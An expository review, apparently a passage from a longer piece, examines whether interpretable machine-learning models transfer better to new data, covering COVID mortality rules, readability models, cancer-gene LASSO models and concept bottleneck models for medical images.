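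Both inputs are medically meaningful, and both carried a spurious correlation when the models were used at another hospital. A clinician who saw only one hospital's model might have caught these correlations, because the oxygen curve from Boston and the albumin curve from Dresden both look wrong. The same clinician would probably have missed a third problem, which could not be seen in the Boston model. Its curve for oxygen pressure in the blood had a sensible shape, with higher risk at very low values, but the relation was much weaker in Dresden.

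Bohlen and colleagues say that small hospitals could use such plots to vet an outside model without access to its training data. This works when a curve contradicts medical knowledge. Otherwise, the hospital needs its own curve for comparison, and a hospital with enough patients to draw a reliable one may barely need the outside model. The study also did not have clinicians read the curves blind to the models' performance, and it reports no accuracy for models retrained without oxygen or albumin. It is therefore evidence that comparing curves can locate a problem, but not that fixing the problem restores accuracy.

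The plots also failed to explain the main result, that the complex models lost more performance when moved between hospitals. Logistic regression, the explainable boosting machine and boosted trees all learned the same directions of effect, including those that reversed between hospitals, so these inputs cannot fully explain the difference. Bohlen and colleagues conclude by elimination that the complex models also relied on subtle patterns specific to each hospital. This is plausible, but nobody has shown what the patterns are.

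The feature ranges of the two hospitals overlapped by more than 90%, so few patients at the new hospital had values outside the training range. The performance losses probably came mainly from changes in what the same values indicated about a patient.

### A three-marker tree from Wuhan

A far simpler model had a harder time. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, used blood samples from 485 patients in the Wuhan region to predict who would die. They narrowed the possible inputs down to three:

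- lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged tissue releases
- C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises with inflammation
- lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell

The resulting decision tree fits on a card. If a patient's LDH is above 365 units per litre, the tree predicts death. Otherwise the prediction depends on cut-offs for the other two markers. Yan and colleagues reported that the tree predicted outcomes more than 10 days in advance with more than 90% accuracy, and described it as a "simple and operable decision rule".

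In *Predicting clinical outcomes among hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, Galanter, Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues (2021) tested the tree on patients admitted to a Chicago hospital between May and August 2020. It had an AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.79). The test covered only 145 of the 207 patients because it excluded pregnant patients and anyone missing any of the three blood test results.

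Tests in other countries also went badly. *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality* reports that the tree failed validation in Dutch patients. Dupuis, De Montmollin and colleagues also examined it in France. Ferreira (2022), in *Time-to-event assessment for the discovery of the proper prognostic value*, describes the tree's performance in three external tests as limited. Xu and colleagues mention a three-marker blood model, apparently the same tree, whose accuracy fell from 90% to between 40% and 50% elsewhere.

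A drop of that size could partly reflect a lower death rate, if "accuracy" here means the share of predicted deaths that were correct. In the Wuhan training data, 174 of 375 patients (46%) died. Suppose a model correctly predicts 90% of deaths and wrongly predicts death for 10% of survivors. At Wuhan's death rate, 88% of its death predictions would be correct, but only half would be at the 10% death rate of the Chicago test group. AUROC does not depend on the death rate in this way, so the poor result in Chicago needs another explanation.

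*Severity and mortality prediction models to triage Indian COVID-19 patients* reports that, in a test on 120 patients, the tree was 88% accurate for death but only 65% accurate for severity. Even the 88% is hard to interpret without knowing how many patients died. In Chicago, predicting that every patient would survive would have been 90% accurate.

### How one cut-off went wrong in Chicago

Galanter and colleagues traced the failure to the first step of the tree, which predicts death for any patient with LDH above 365. LDH averaged 274 in the Wuhan patients and 386 in the Chicago ones. The tree therefore predicted death for more than a quarter of the Chicago patients with a measurement, although only about one patient in ten died. They add that LDH was similarly high in a group of London patients, and that the tree did poorly there too. They could not say why LDH was higher in Chicago, but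 suggest that patients may have reached hospital at a later stage of the infection.

They also tested seven other models from China, all logistic regressions. The table compares the tree with the six that also came from Wuhan and predicted death.

| Inputs | AUROC reported in Wuhan | AUROC in Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| LDH, CRP, lymphocyte percentage (the tree) | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Age, LDH, CRP | 0.95 | 0.89 |
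| Age, LDH, lymphocyte count, oxygen saturation | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Urea nitrogen, D-dimer | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Urea nitrogen, D-dimer, lymphocyte percentage | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Age, sex, CRP, creatinine, three blood cell counts | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Age, CRP, D-dimer, lymphocyte count | 0.90 | 0.68 |

All seven models are short and readable, and their results in Chicago ranged from poor to very good. The best, from *Development and validation of prognosis model of mortality risk in patients*, uses two of the tree's three markers and replaces the third with age. It at least matched the 0.84 scored by a random forest that Galanter and colleagues had trained on earlier patients at their own hospital. But the test group included only 21 deaths, so small differences between models mean little.

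Galanter and colleagues suggest that regressions may perform better than a tree when LDH levels change. Suppose every Chicago patient's LDH were 112 units higher than it would have been in Wuhan, the difference between the two averages. A patient who would have measured 260 in Wuhan would measure 372 in Chicago, and the tree's prediction would change from possible survival to certain death. A regression multiplies LDH by a weight and adds the result to the patient's score, so every score would rise by the same amount. The ranking of patients would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. The predicted risks would all be too high, but a hospital could correct that with a single adjustment.

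The missing age variable probably mattered too. The three models without it were all among the weaker ones in Chicago. *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults* (Gupta, Marks and colleagues, 2020) found that age alone predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.76 among 411 patients in London. The 22 published models tested there were 13 points scores and nine logistic regressions.

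Gupta and colleagues also asked whether using the models would lead to better decisions. For this they calculated the net benefit of each one:

sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Net benefit is the share of all patients whom the model correctly flags, minus w times the share whom it wrongly flags, where w reflects how much a false alarm matters. For a hospital that would act on a 20% risk, w is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, so four false alarms cancel out one correct warning. Even after the researchers adjusted the models' predicted risks to fit the London patients, none of the 22 models had a consistently higher net benefit than the best single measurement, which was age for predicting death and oxygen saturation for predicting deterioration.

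Many simple models failed, so keeping a model simple does not guarantee that it will transfer to another hospital. But these studies cannot show that opaque models would have done better, because neither team tested an opaque model from another hospital.

### Blood samples taken close to the outcome

The way Yan and colleagues built their training data may be another cause. Most patients had several blood tests during their stay, and *Reliable and Interpretable Mortality Prediction With Strong Foresight in COVID-19 Patients* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Yan's team used the final samples. For patients who died, the final sample could come from their last days, when their organs were failing. For survivors, it came when they were nearly ready to go home. A decision tree can easily separate these two groups, but a doctor deciding where to send a new patient only has blood taken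 at admission.

Bai and colleagues trained a random forest on the tree's three markers and two others, using admission samples from 1,352 patients at another Wuhan hospital. On 81 patients in Würzburg, Germany, it had an AUROC of 0.85 and was more than 90% accurate. The accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because 72 of the 81 patients survived and predicting survival for everyone would have been 89% accurate. The AUROC is more informative, but it depends on only nine deaths. Still, an opaque model with much the same inputs did reasonably well in another country, perhaps partly because of when the samples were taken.

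However, timing cannot easily explain the Chicago result. A tree trained on late samples should miss deaths when doctors use it early, because patients who will later die do not yet have very abnormal blood. Galanter and colleagues mainly describe the tree predicting too many deaths instead. Both problems could have occurred together, but the higher LDH levels fit the Chicago result better than timing does.

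Moving the cut-offs might not have been enough either. LDH and lymphocyte counts helped to predict death in the neurofilament study's own Italian patients, so the researchers built a new model from the same three markers plus age and sex. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 on its training patients and 0.88 on early samples from a second group, but only 0.60 in a third group, which was not significantly better than guessing. The relation between these markers and death seems to vary between groups of patients. Ferreira's more general explanation is that the original tree had overfitted a small dataset.

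### Why reading the tree gave no warning

Every part of the Wuhan tree makes medical sense, so a reader looking for something like the asthma rule would have found nothing. For example, severe COVID-19 damages tissue, and damaged tissue releases LDH. Yan and colleagues noted that their finding agreed with existing medical knowledge.

The faults lay in information missing from the tree. It gives a cut-off of 365, but not the day the blood was taken, the share of training patients who died, or the usual LDH level at another hospital. Readers would have had to look for these in the description of the study or in their own records. When the paper appeared, Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper using machine learning tools to identify three biomarkers* carried a comment from Duc Pham, a professor of engineering, who called it "a very good and straightforward application of pattern classification".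 Pham asked for more test data and wondered whether the researchers had left out any relevant markers, a good question given the absence of age, but did not mention when the samples were taken. An informed reader could therefore approve of the model and miss the problem, though one quick reaction cannot show what most experts would have noticed.

Being able to read the tree was more useful once a hospital had its own data. Anyone at the Chicago hospital could have compared the cut-off of 365 with recent LDH results there and seen that the tree would predict far too many deaths. This check takes minutes and requires no record of who died. A random forest could also be checked by running it on local patients and looking at its predictions, but that would not show which input caused the overprediction.

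Other hospitals can also easily test a short published rule, which is partly why researchers in several countries could find this one's faults so quickly. By contrast, Galanter and colleagues could test only eight of the COVID-19 models they found in 41 papers on their patients. Some of the others used measurements that the hospital did not have, and some papers left out the weights needed to calculate a prediction, even though most of the models were simple regressions.

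## Predicting how hard a text is to read

The hospital models all started from a table of named measurements, such as heart rate and albumin, but text doesn't come with such a table. Anyone building a transparent model of text must first choose what to measure, whereas an opaque model can learn its own measurements from the raw words. Van der Sluis and van den Broek (2025) compared the two approaches in *Model interpretability enhances domain generalization in the case of textual complexity modeling*. They trained hundreds of models to tell easy Wikipedia articles from difficult ones. Then, without retraining, they checked how well the models' scores matched the difficulty people reported when reading newspaper articles.

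### Four combinations of inputs and models

The training data consisted of 50,000 Wikipedia articles in pairs. One article in each pair came from English Wikipedia and the other, on the same topic, from Simple English Wikipedia, an edition for people who need plainer language. The models had to tell the two apart. The pairing prevented them from using topic to do so, but they could still use any other difference between the two websites. For example, they could take a shortcut by relying on habits of wording that don't make a text harder to read.

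Some models received features from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Experiments have shown, for example, that people take longer to recognise long words and to connect words far apart in a sentence. In "the dog that the neighbours complained about barked", five words separate "dog" from "barked". The features include word length, these distances, how predictable each word is, how much neighbouring sentences have in common and how often connectives such as "because" appear. The other models received embeddings from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT converts each word into 768 numbers, and the researchers averaged these over the whole text.

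Each set of inputs went into both linear models and neural networks. The linear models calculate

log-odds of "difficult" = β₀ + Σ βⱼxⱼ + Σ βⱼₖxⱼxₖ + Σ βⱼₖₗxⱼxₖxₗ,

where each x is one input and each β is a weight. The last two sums contain products of two or three inputs, which researchers call interactions. Some models had no products and some stopped at pairs. A penalty on the weights removes terms that contribute little. The neural networks had one to three layers and could learn more complicated combinations.

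| Inputs | Combined by | Number of models | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psycholinguistic features | Linear model | 59 | Yes, if it is short |
| Psycholinguistic features | Neural network | 83 | No |
| BERT embeddings | Linear model | 61 | No |
| BERT embeddings | Neural network | 83 | No |

Van der Sluis and van den Broek tried 77,640 configurations to get these models. They count all 120 linear models as interpretable and the 166 networks as opaque, but they also say that only the linear models with psycholinguistic features are inherently interpretable. A reader cannot interpret a weight on one of BERT's 768 numbers, so only 59 of the 120 linear models are transparent.

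### The best models on Wikipedia were not the best with readers

For the external test, 30 people in a laboratory read 18 *Guardian* articles, cut to 1,200 characters, and rated how hard they were to process. Eye tracking provided a check on the ratings. Both the inputs and their relation to the label changed, because the texts were now journalism and the label was the difficulty that people felt rather than the website an article came from.

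On Wikipedia, the opaque models did better. BERT embeddings beat the psycholinguistic features, and neural networks beat linear models. Vec2Read, an existing neural network for readability, was the most accurate model and classified 97.09% of the test articles correctly.

With the readers, the psycholinguistic features instead beat the embeddings by a large margin, and the linear models that used them did best. The researchers used Pearson's correlation r to measure agreement. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. The best BERT model reached 0.484, which corresponds to about 23% of the variation in difficulty. ChatGPT 3.5, which rated each text three times without any training on the Wikipedia articles, reached 0.421. Van der Sluis and van den Broek plot the transparent models' correlations without stating the highest one in the text, but it must be above 0.484, since they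 report that these models did best.

No model that sees only the text could match every reader's rating. Thome, Hertweck and Conrad point out in *Predicting Perceived Text Complexity* that perceived difficulty also depends on a reader's prior knowledge, language proficiency and cognitive abilities.

Some earlier readability models lost accuracy on new texts. Van der Sluis and van den Broek list three that researchers trained on one collection of graded texts and tested on another. The models' correlations fell from 0.74 to 0.49, from 0.92 to 0.69 and from 0.90 to 0.73. CAREC, a regression on engineered features, had a correlation of 0.57 on one collection and 0.58 on another. Two of the three models that lost accuracy still had higher correlations than CAREC, which makes its stability less impressive, although they were tested on different texts.

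### What the interactions added

The linear models with psycholinguistic features matched the readers best when they included products of three features, although products of two were best on Wikipedia. Van der Sluis and van den Broek suggest that products help because all the features in a product must be present together to influence the prediction, so a meaningless change in one of them does little. This is only partly right, because raising x₁ by one unit in a term βx₁x₂x₃ changes the score by βx₂x₃, which is small if x₂ or x₃ is small but can be large if both are large.

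Some evidence suggests that products of features are more stable than single features. Several single features were linked to harder text in one dataset and easier text in the other. For instance, *Guardian* articles whose sentences had more in common were harder for readers, the opposite of what the researchers expected from the Wikipedia data. The products agreed better across the two datasets. However, half of the ten two-way products with the largest weights combine two versions of the same measure, such as word length in characters and in syllables. These mostly let the model fit a curve instead of a straight line, so they are weak evidence that difficulty comes from several causes acting together.

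The interactions also make the models much harder to read. Judging by the settings van der Sluis and van den Broek describe, only one of the 59 transparent models used single features alone. The others started with 50 to 2,700 terms, and the penalty then removed some. Larger models generally matched the readers better, so the ones that transferred best were probably among the least readable. Nobody could check 2,000 weights in such a model the way doctors checked the asthma curve. The researchers call these models "principally interpretable" but acknowledge that their many interactions make the individual weights hard to interpret.

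### Eighteen articles and two old language models

Each model gives an article one score, so the 540 readings test only 18 predictions per model. If each article counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.78 for a correlation of 0.484, and from slightly below zero to 0.74 for ChatGPT's 0.421. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because every model scored the same articles, but another 18 articles could easily put ChatGPT ahead of the best BERT model. The gap between the two sets of features is more convincing because it appeared across whole groups of models.

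The reader data may be noisy. One interaction, which combines word predictability, overlap between sentences and a measure of word meaning, had a correlation of −0.06 with difficulty on Wikipedia but −0.70 with the readers' ratings. A real difference between the datasets could explain some of this gap, but luck probably explains some of it too.

The choice of articles may also have helped the transparent models. The researchers used a preliminary complexity model to pick 18 articles at the easiest, middle and hardest levels from a pool of 14,856. If that model relied on features similar to the psycholinguistic ones, the 18 articles would differ most in what those features measure.

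The opaque models are also old. BERT dates from 2018, and ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations behind the models of late 2026. Van der Sluis and van den Broek doubt that newer embeddings would do much better, because BERT has been competitive with other language models at classifying texts by difficulty. But BERT already did well at classification here, so its competitiveness there is only weak evidence of how well newer models would match readers. ChatGPT also roughly equalled the best BERT models with no training on the task, which gives some reason to expect progress.

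*Surprisal Takes It All* (2025) uses a larger dataset for this kind of test, with the eye movements of 360 people who read 30 *Guardian* articles. Each article has an original and a simplified version, so researchers can study the effect of the writing while the content stays much the same. The paper proposes measuring readability by average surprisal. A word's surprisal is −log p, where p is the word's probability given the words before it, so unexpected words score higher. This measure is easy to understand, even if an opaque language model supplies the probabilities. The contrast between transparent features and opaque models is therefore less sharp than the two-by-two design suggests.

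### Readability or prior knowledge

The psycholinguistic features came from experiments on what slows readers down, and the external test measured how hard readers found a text. The models that used these features therefore had information about reading difficulty built in before training. The BERT models had to learn what makes a text hard from labels that recorded only which website it came from.

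The transparent models' advantage came from putting informed features into a restricted model. Neural networks given the same psycholinguistic features matched the readers much less well, because a flexible network could still combine good features in ways that suited only Wikipedia. The linear form was not enough on its own either, since linear models and neural networks matched the readers about equally well when both used BERT embeddings.

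The word-sequence models in the study support the same conclusion. They estimate how likely a text is from counts of short runs of words, adding up the log-probabilities. They were about as accurate on Wikipedia as the models with psycholinguistic features, but they matched the readers less well than ChatGPT did. They are simple, but they were not built on theories of reading. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the researchers used two models on Wikipedia, comparing a text's probability under a model of ordinary English with its probability under a model of simple English. For the reader test, they used only the model of ordinary English.

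Much of what helps predict reading difficulty may have been known for decades, since readability formulas have long relied on word length. Word length in characters multiplied by word length in syllables had a correlation of 0.58 with the readers' ratings, higher than any BERT model. With only 18 articles, this correlation is as uncertain as the others, but the product also had a correlation of 0.43 with difficulty on Wikipedia, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

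These results support only the restriction route, since nobody corrected a model after reading it. Van der Sluis and van den Broek could reply that people can use their knowledge only when the features are readable. A psychologist can argue that word length matters, but would have no basis for judging one of BERT's 768 numbers. This is a good reason to want meaningful inputs, but it doesn't fully support the stronger claim in their title. People can also supply the same inputs to an opaque model, as van der Sluis and van den Broek did with their networks.

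The intensive-care models fit this explanation, since Bohlen and colleagues also gave every model the same hand-picked inputs and found that the simpler ones transferred better. To separate the effect of readability from the effect of knowledge, researchers would need transparent models whose features nobody chose with the target in mind. A study of cancer genes comes close.

### Shorter lists of genes

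Crawford, Chikina and Greene (2024), in *Best holdout assessment is sufficient for cancer transcriptomic model selection*, tested a common belief in genomics, that a model using fewer genes will hold up better on new data. Their models predicted whether a tumour had a mutation in a particular cancer gene, based on the activity of about 16,000 genes. The researchers did not choose those inputs by theory. Instead, they used a form of logistic regression called LASSO, which selects genes itself by minimising

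C × error on the training data + Σ |wⱼ|,

where wⱼ is the weight on gene j. A smaller C makes the penalty matter more, so more weights become exactly zero and the list of genes gets shorter.

For each mutation, Crawford and colleagues trained models with many values of C and chose two. The "best" model had the highest performance on held-out data from the same source. The "smallest good" model had the strongest penalty among those within one standard error of the best. It typically used around 10 genes, compared with around 100 for the best model. This closely follows Rudin's advice to look for a simple model among those with nearly the best accuracy.

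They then compared the two models on kinds of data absent from training. One experiment trained models on 9,074 human tumours and tested them on 1,402 cell lines (cancer cells grown in laboratories), and another did the reverse. A third left one type of cancer out of the training data and tested the models on it. The researchers also repeated the first experiment with neural networks, using the number of units in the first layer as the measure of size. The table counts the cases in which each model did better. Each case is one mutation, except in the third experiment, where it is one mutation in one type of cancer.

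| Test | Best model won | Smallest good model won | Same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours to cell lines | 37 | 24 | 10 |
| Cell lines to tumours | 30 | 25 | 11 |
| New type of cancer | 135 | 130 | 26 |
| Tumours to cell lines, neural networks | 28 | 21 | 22 |

The smaller model won less often in every test, and none of the differences in the three LASSO tests was statistically significant. A researcher also couldn't easily learn which mutations suit the smaller model. For the gene *NF1*, the larger model did better on cell lines but the smaller one did better on uterine cancer. For *PIK3CA*, the smaller model did better on cell lines, while a lighter penalty worked best on rectal cancer.

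This is strong evidence against a general rule that shorter models transfer better, because it covers about 70 mutations and several kinds of shift. It does not compare transparent models with opaque ones, since a person can look up the weights even in a list of 100 genes. Lists a tenth as long did not consistently do worse on new data, so a laboratory that prefers a shorter list because it is cheaper or easier to understand may lose little.

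Van der Sluis and van den Broek's results were more favourable to interpretable models. They suggest that interactions may explain this, but the source of the features is a better explanation. LASSO picked genes because they predicted the label in the training data, so it could keep a spurious correlation as easily as a real one. The psycholinguistic features had support from experiments on readers before they were used to model Wikipedia articles. Interactions seem an unlikely explanation because Crawford and colleagues found much the same pattern with neural networks and boosted trees, both of which can learn interactions.

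### Sixteen transparent methods on 216 datasets

Transparent methods also differ from one another in how well they cope with new data. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, compared 16 of them on 216 real datasets, 137 with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes. For the numerical datasets, they sorted the examples by outcome, trained on three quarters of the range and tested on the remaining quarter. For house prices, a model might learn from the cheaper houses and then have to value the most expensive ones.

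When the test data resembled the training data, the explainable boosting machine, the additive model from the hospital studies, was clearly the most accurate. When the outcomes lay in the missing quarter, plain linear regression and decision trees fell in the rankings, while LASSO and k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar training examples, rose. Plain linear regression fell even though it is about as readable as a model can be. LASSO is the same model with a penalty on the weights, which suggests that the penalty helped. For the yes-or-no datasets, Billa and colleagues changed the proportion of positive cases by up to a factor of two, and the differences between methods became smaller.

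The benchmark is broad, but it included no opaque models, so it cannot show whether transparent models transfer better. Its main comparisons are rankings, and a method can rise in a ranking while its accuracy falls if the other methods' accuracy falls further. The researchers also did not deliberately break the link between a feature and the outcome.

### When home accuracy is a good guide

Crawford and colleagues recommend choosing whichever model does best on held-out data from the original source, because performance there usually tracked performance elsewhere. Following that advice in the readability study would have led to a poor choice, since Vec2Read was the most accurate model on Wikipedia but matched the readers less well than an untrained ChatGPT.

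The labels probably explain the difference. A mutation in *NF1* means the same thing in a tumour and in a cell line, so a model that detects it well in one has a reasonable chance of detecting it in the other. The readability models learned to recognise which website an article came from, and the researchers then used them to predict how hard people would find a text to read. A model can identify the website very well without learning much about reading difficulty.

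## Medical image models that must reason through named findings

A readability model can start from word length, but an X-ray model starts from pixels, and a weight on one pixel would tell a radiologist nothing. A concept bottleneck gives such a model meaningful inputs partway through. A network g converts the image x into scores for named findings, such as "bone spur", and a simpler model f turns those scores into a label. If f is linear, it calculates

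score for the diagnosis = b + Σ wⱼcⱼ,

where cⱼ is the score for finding j, wⱼ is its weight and b is a constant. A doctor can read the weights as well as the scores, but g is usually a deep network, so the model is transparent only from the findings onwards.

### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn an ordinary image network into a bottleneck when the training images come with concept labels. They used 36,369 knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour. In one version, they trained g and f together by minimising

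label error + λ × concept error,

where a small λ lets the scores drift away from what their names suggest. In the other versions, they trained g on the concepts alone, and trained f either on g's scores or on the true concepts.

On held-out images, the bottleneck models did about as well as ordinary networks. The jointly trained bottleneck model was slightly better at grading arthritis (a typical error of 0.418 grades, against 0.441) and slightly worse at naming birds (19.9% wrong, against 17.5%).

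The researchers then cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species had its own kind of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. At test time, the researchers shuffled the backgrounds across species.

| Model | Birds misidentified after the shuffle |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 62.7% |
| Bottleneck, g and f trained together | 48.2% |
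| Bottleneck, f trained on g's scores | 49.6% |
| Bottleneck, f trained on the true concepts | 48.2% |

The background predicted the species perfectly in training. It predicted an attribute such as black wings much less well because, as Koh and colleagues explain, many species share that attribute.

The bottleneck models still got almost half the birds wrong. One likely reason is that the researchers gave every bird of a species the same attributes. A network could therefore predict the species from the background, and all 112 attributes from the species. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and say they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

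### Findings from the medical literature

*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces KnoBo, a bottleneck for chest X-rays and pictures of skin lesions that needs no concept labels from doctors. The system searches 5.5 million articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, for passages about each diagnosis. GPT-4 turns the passages into yes-or-no questions about the image, such as "Is there lung collapse?", and each new question becomes the next search. The researchers kept the 150 questions that a classifier could answer most accurately.

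They trained those classifiers on a public collection of X-rays paired with doctors' reports. For each question, another language model labelled 2,000 reports by whether each one implied a yes. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the answer from image features produced by a vision network. No similar collection existed for skin, so they used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to caption 56,590 pictures.

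The last step is a linear layer from the 150 answers to the diagnosis. Its training minimises the usual classification error plus a penalty:

penalty = average over all weights of |tanh(w) − s|.

Here s is the sign that medical knowledge suggests for a weight w. A language model sets s to +1 if the finding should make the diagnosis more likely and −1 if less likely. Tanh maps any weight to a value between −1 and 1. If s is +1, the penalty is 0.04 for a weight of 2, 1 for a weight of 0 and 1.96 for a weight of −2. A penalty like this would have discouraged the negative weight on asthma in the pneumonia model.

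Unlike the LASSO penalty in the cancer gene study, KnoBo's penalty pushes weights away from zero, so the model tends to use all 150 findings. This makes the model harder to interpret, but stops it from relying on the few findings that correlate most strongly with a shortcut.

### Ten datasets with the link reversed

Yang and colleagues tested KnoBo on ten datasets that they had arranged to contain a shortcut. Each dataset has two diagnoses, and in the training images all the patients with one diagnosis came from one group and all those with the other came from a second group. For example, the benign lesions might all come from Barcelona and the malignant ones from Vienna. The test images reversed the pairing.

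The table gives accuracy on the reversed images, where guessing would score 50%. The opaque network is a large vision model that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on each dataset. The control is an opaque model whose vision network had also learned from KnoBo's concept labels.

| What predicted the diagnosis in training | Opaque network | Control | KnoBo |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays: sex | 30.9% | 74.3% | 78.6% |
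| X-rays: age (up to 30, or 60 and over) | 3.2% | 53.8% | 38.8% |
| X-rays: standing or lying down | 2.7% | 39.0% | 45.3% |
| X-rays: race (white or Black) | 48.2% | 76.4% | 79.0% |
| X-rays: source dataset | 0.1% | 31.8% | 52.3% |
| Skin: sex | 69.0% | 78.3% | 79.7% |
| Skin: age (up to 30, or 70 and over) | 61.3% | 66.0% | 67.7% |
| Skin: head or limbs | 38.3% | 50.2% | 58.8% |
| Skin: light or dark skin | 59.2% | 73.1% | 75.8% |
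| Skin: hospital (Barcelona or Vienna) | 10.0% | 27.9% | 77.5% |

Yang and colleagues report that KnoBo improves on the opaque network by an average of 41.8 percentage points on X-rays (from 17.0% to 58.8%) and 22.9 points on skin images (from 47.6% to 70.5%). KnoBo's five skin results average 71.9%, however, so the skin gain may be slightly larger than they report.

These improvements are large, but the starting point was very low. The opaque network's 0.1% in the source dataset test means it had learned to recognise where an X-ray came from and almost nothing about the disease. KnoBo avoided that extreme, but it did worse than guessing in the age and position tests, so it was still using those shortcuts. An average of 58.8% on a two-way choice is too low for clinical use.

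The test is also harsher than most real cases of using a model at a new hospital. A real training set usually contains some exceptions to the misleading pattern, and a new hospital rarely reverses the pattern completely. The results therefore measure how strongly each model depends on a shortcut rather than its accuracy at a typical new hospital.

On held-out images with the original pairing, KnoBo scored 89.7% on X-rays and 86.0% on skin, compared with 96.7% and 95.6% for the opaque network. This gap is hard to interpret because using the shortcut raises accuracy on these images. Ten ordinary datasets with random splits give a better comparison. On X-rays, KnoBo averaged 73.1%, ahead of the fine-tuned network's 70.2% but just behind the best fully opaque model's 73.8%. On skin, it averaged 78.1% to an opaque model's 84.3%, so a skin clinic whose future patients resemble its past ones would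 lose about six points of accuracy by switching to KnoBo. Yang and colleagues attribute the skin result to the machine-written captions.

### What produced the gain

KnoBo differs from the fine-tuned network in several ways. The researchers' other models and ablations (versions of KnoBo with one part removed) help separate the effects of these differences.

| Model | X-rays, reversed | Skin, reversed |
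|---|---|---|
| Opaque network, fine-tuned | 17.0% | 47.6% |
| Same network left unchanged, new linear layer on top | 30.7% | 52.1% |
| Control: network trained on concept labels, then a linear layer | 55.1% | 59.1% |
| KnoBo's concepts plus an opaque bypass | 30.6% | 52.0% |
| KnoBo without the sign penalty | 48.1% | 69.1% |
| KnoBo without its trained concept classifiers | 51.5% | 69.4% |
| KnoBo | 58.8% | 70.5% |

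About a third of the X-ray gain comes from leaving the vision network unchanged, which doesn't involve concepts. Training the network on the concept labels raises accuracy to 55.1%, so an opaque model achieved 38.1 points of the 41.8-point gain. On skin images, this opaque control achieved only half of the gain.

KnoBo's advantage over the control comes mostly from the two tests that involved the source of the images. It was 20 points ahead when X-rays came from different datasets and 50 ahead when skin pictures came from different hospitals. Its lead averaged less than two points across the other eight tests. The bottleneck may filter out many traces of a particular scanner or camera because none of the 150 questions are about them. By contrast, a patient's age and position change how a chest looks, which can affect the answers to medical questions.

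However, the control gave up more accuracy on the ordinary X-ray datasets for its robustness, averaging 67.0%, six points below KnoBo. The bottleneck therefore helped preserve accuracy on ordinary images, even though it added little on the reversed ones.

The result for the bypass model, PCBM-h, supports the restriction route most directly. PCBM-h is an existing design that used the same list of concepts as KnoBo but added a second, opaque path from the image to the diagnosis. Its accuracy on the reversed images was almost identical to that of the unchanged network with no concepts. A doctor could still read the concept weights, but the shortcut affected the diagnosis through the opaque path.

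Medical knowledge entered KnoBo through the choice of questions and through the expected signs. On X-rays, removing the penalty that enforced these signs lowered KnoBo's score by 10.7 points, leaving it below the opaque control. On skin images, the signs added 1.4 points. The articles mattered much less. When GPT-4 wrote the questions without reading any documents, average accuracy over the original and reversed pairings fell from 74.3% to 72.9% on X-rays and did not fall on skin images. GPT-4 presumably knew most of the relevant medicine already. *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) also added clinical knowledge to a bottleneck, and a conference reviewer noted that this helped especially on out-of-domain data.

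The effect of the extra images and reports is harder to separate from the effect of the rest of the method. Every model used a vision network already trained on medical images from the same collections, so this earlier training was not enough to protect the fine-tuned network. KnoBo's protection came from turning the reports into answers to specific questions. Cutting the number of reports per question from 2,000 to 100 lowered its overall X-ray score only from 73.7% to 72.1%.

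Training on images and text can help an opaque model under milder conditions. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* compared models that grade eye disease from photographs of the retina. When two models with no bottleneck were moved to a second dataset, AUROC fell by 0.070 for the one trained on medical images with text and by 0.286 for the one trained on 1.6 million retinal images without text.

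Nobody read or edited KnoBo's weights before the test. On X-rays, most of its gain seems to come from teaching the model about medical findings, much as the readability models benefited from features that psychologists had chosen.

### Information hidden in the scores

The bottleneck can block a shortcut only if the concept scores contain little besides the concepts. Two 2021 papers, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* by Mahinpei and colleagues and *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, questioned whether this holds. A score is a number with many decimal places, so it can carry information beyond the concept it is named after, which researchers call concept leakage.

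Suppose a model asks whether an X-ray shows ground-glass opacity (a hazy patch in the lung) and whether it shows ground-glass opacity in both lungs. KnoBo's automatic process produced this very pair of questions. Suppose also that traces of the hospital slightly affect one of the two scores:

| Patient | First score | Second score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, opacity in both lungs | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
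| Hospital A, no opacity | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Hospital B, opacity in both lungs | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Hospital B, no opacity | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

A linear layer with weights of 100 and −100 would add 4 points for every patient at hospital A and none at hospital B. It would identify the hospital perfectly without using the opacity. Someone reading the weights would see two sensible medical findings, though the opposite signs should look suspicious.

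Koh and colleagues found signs of leakage in one of their models. When they trained a knee model with a very small λ and then replaced its concept scores with the true values, its errors increased slightly. The true values should have reduced the errors if the scores had represented only the named concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used the same knee and bird tasks and warns that its results depend heavily on λ.

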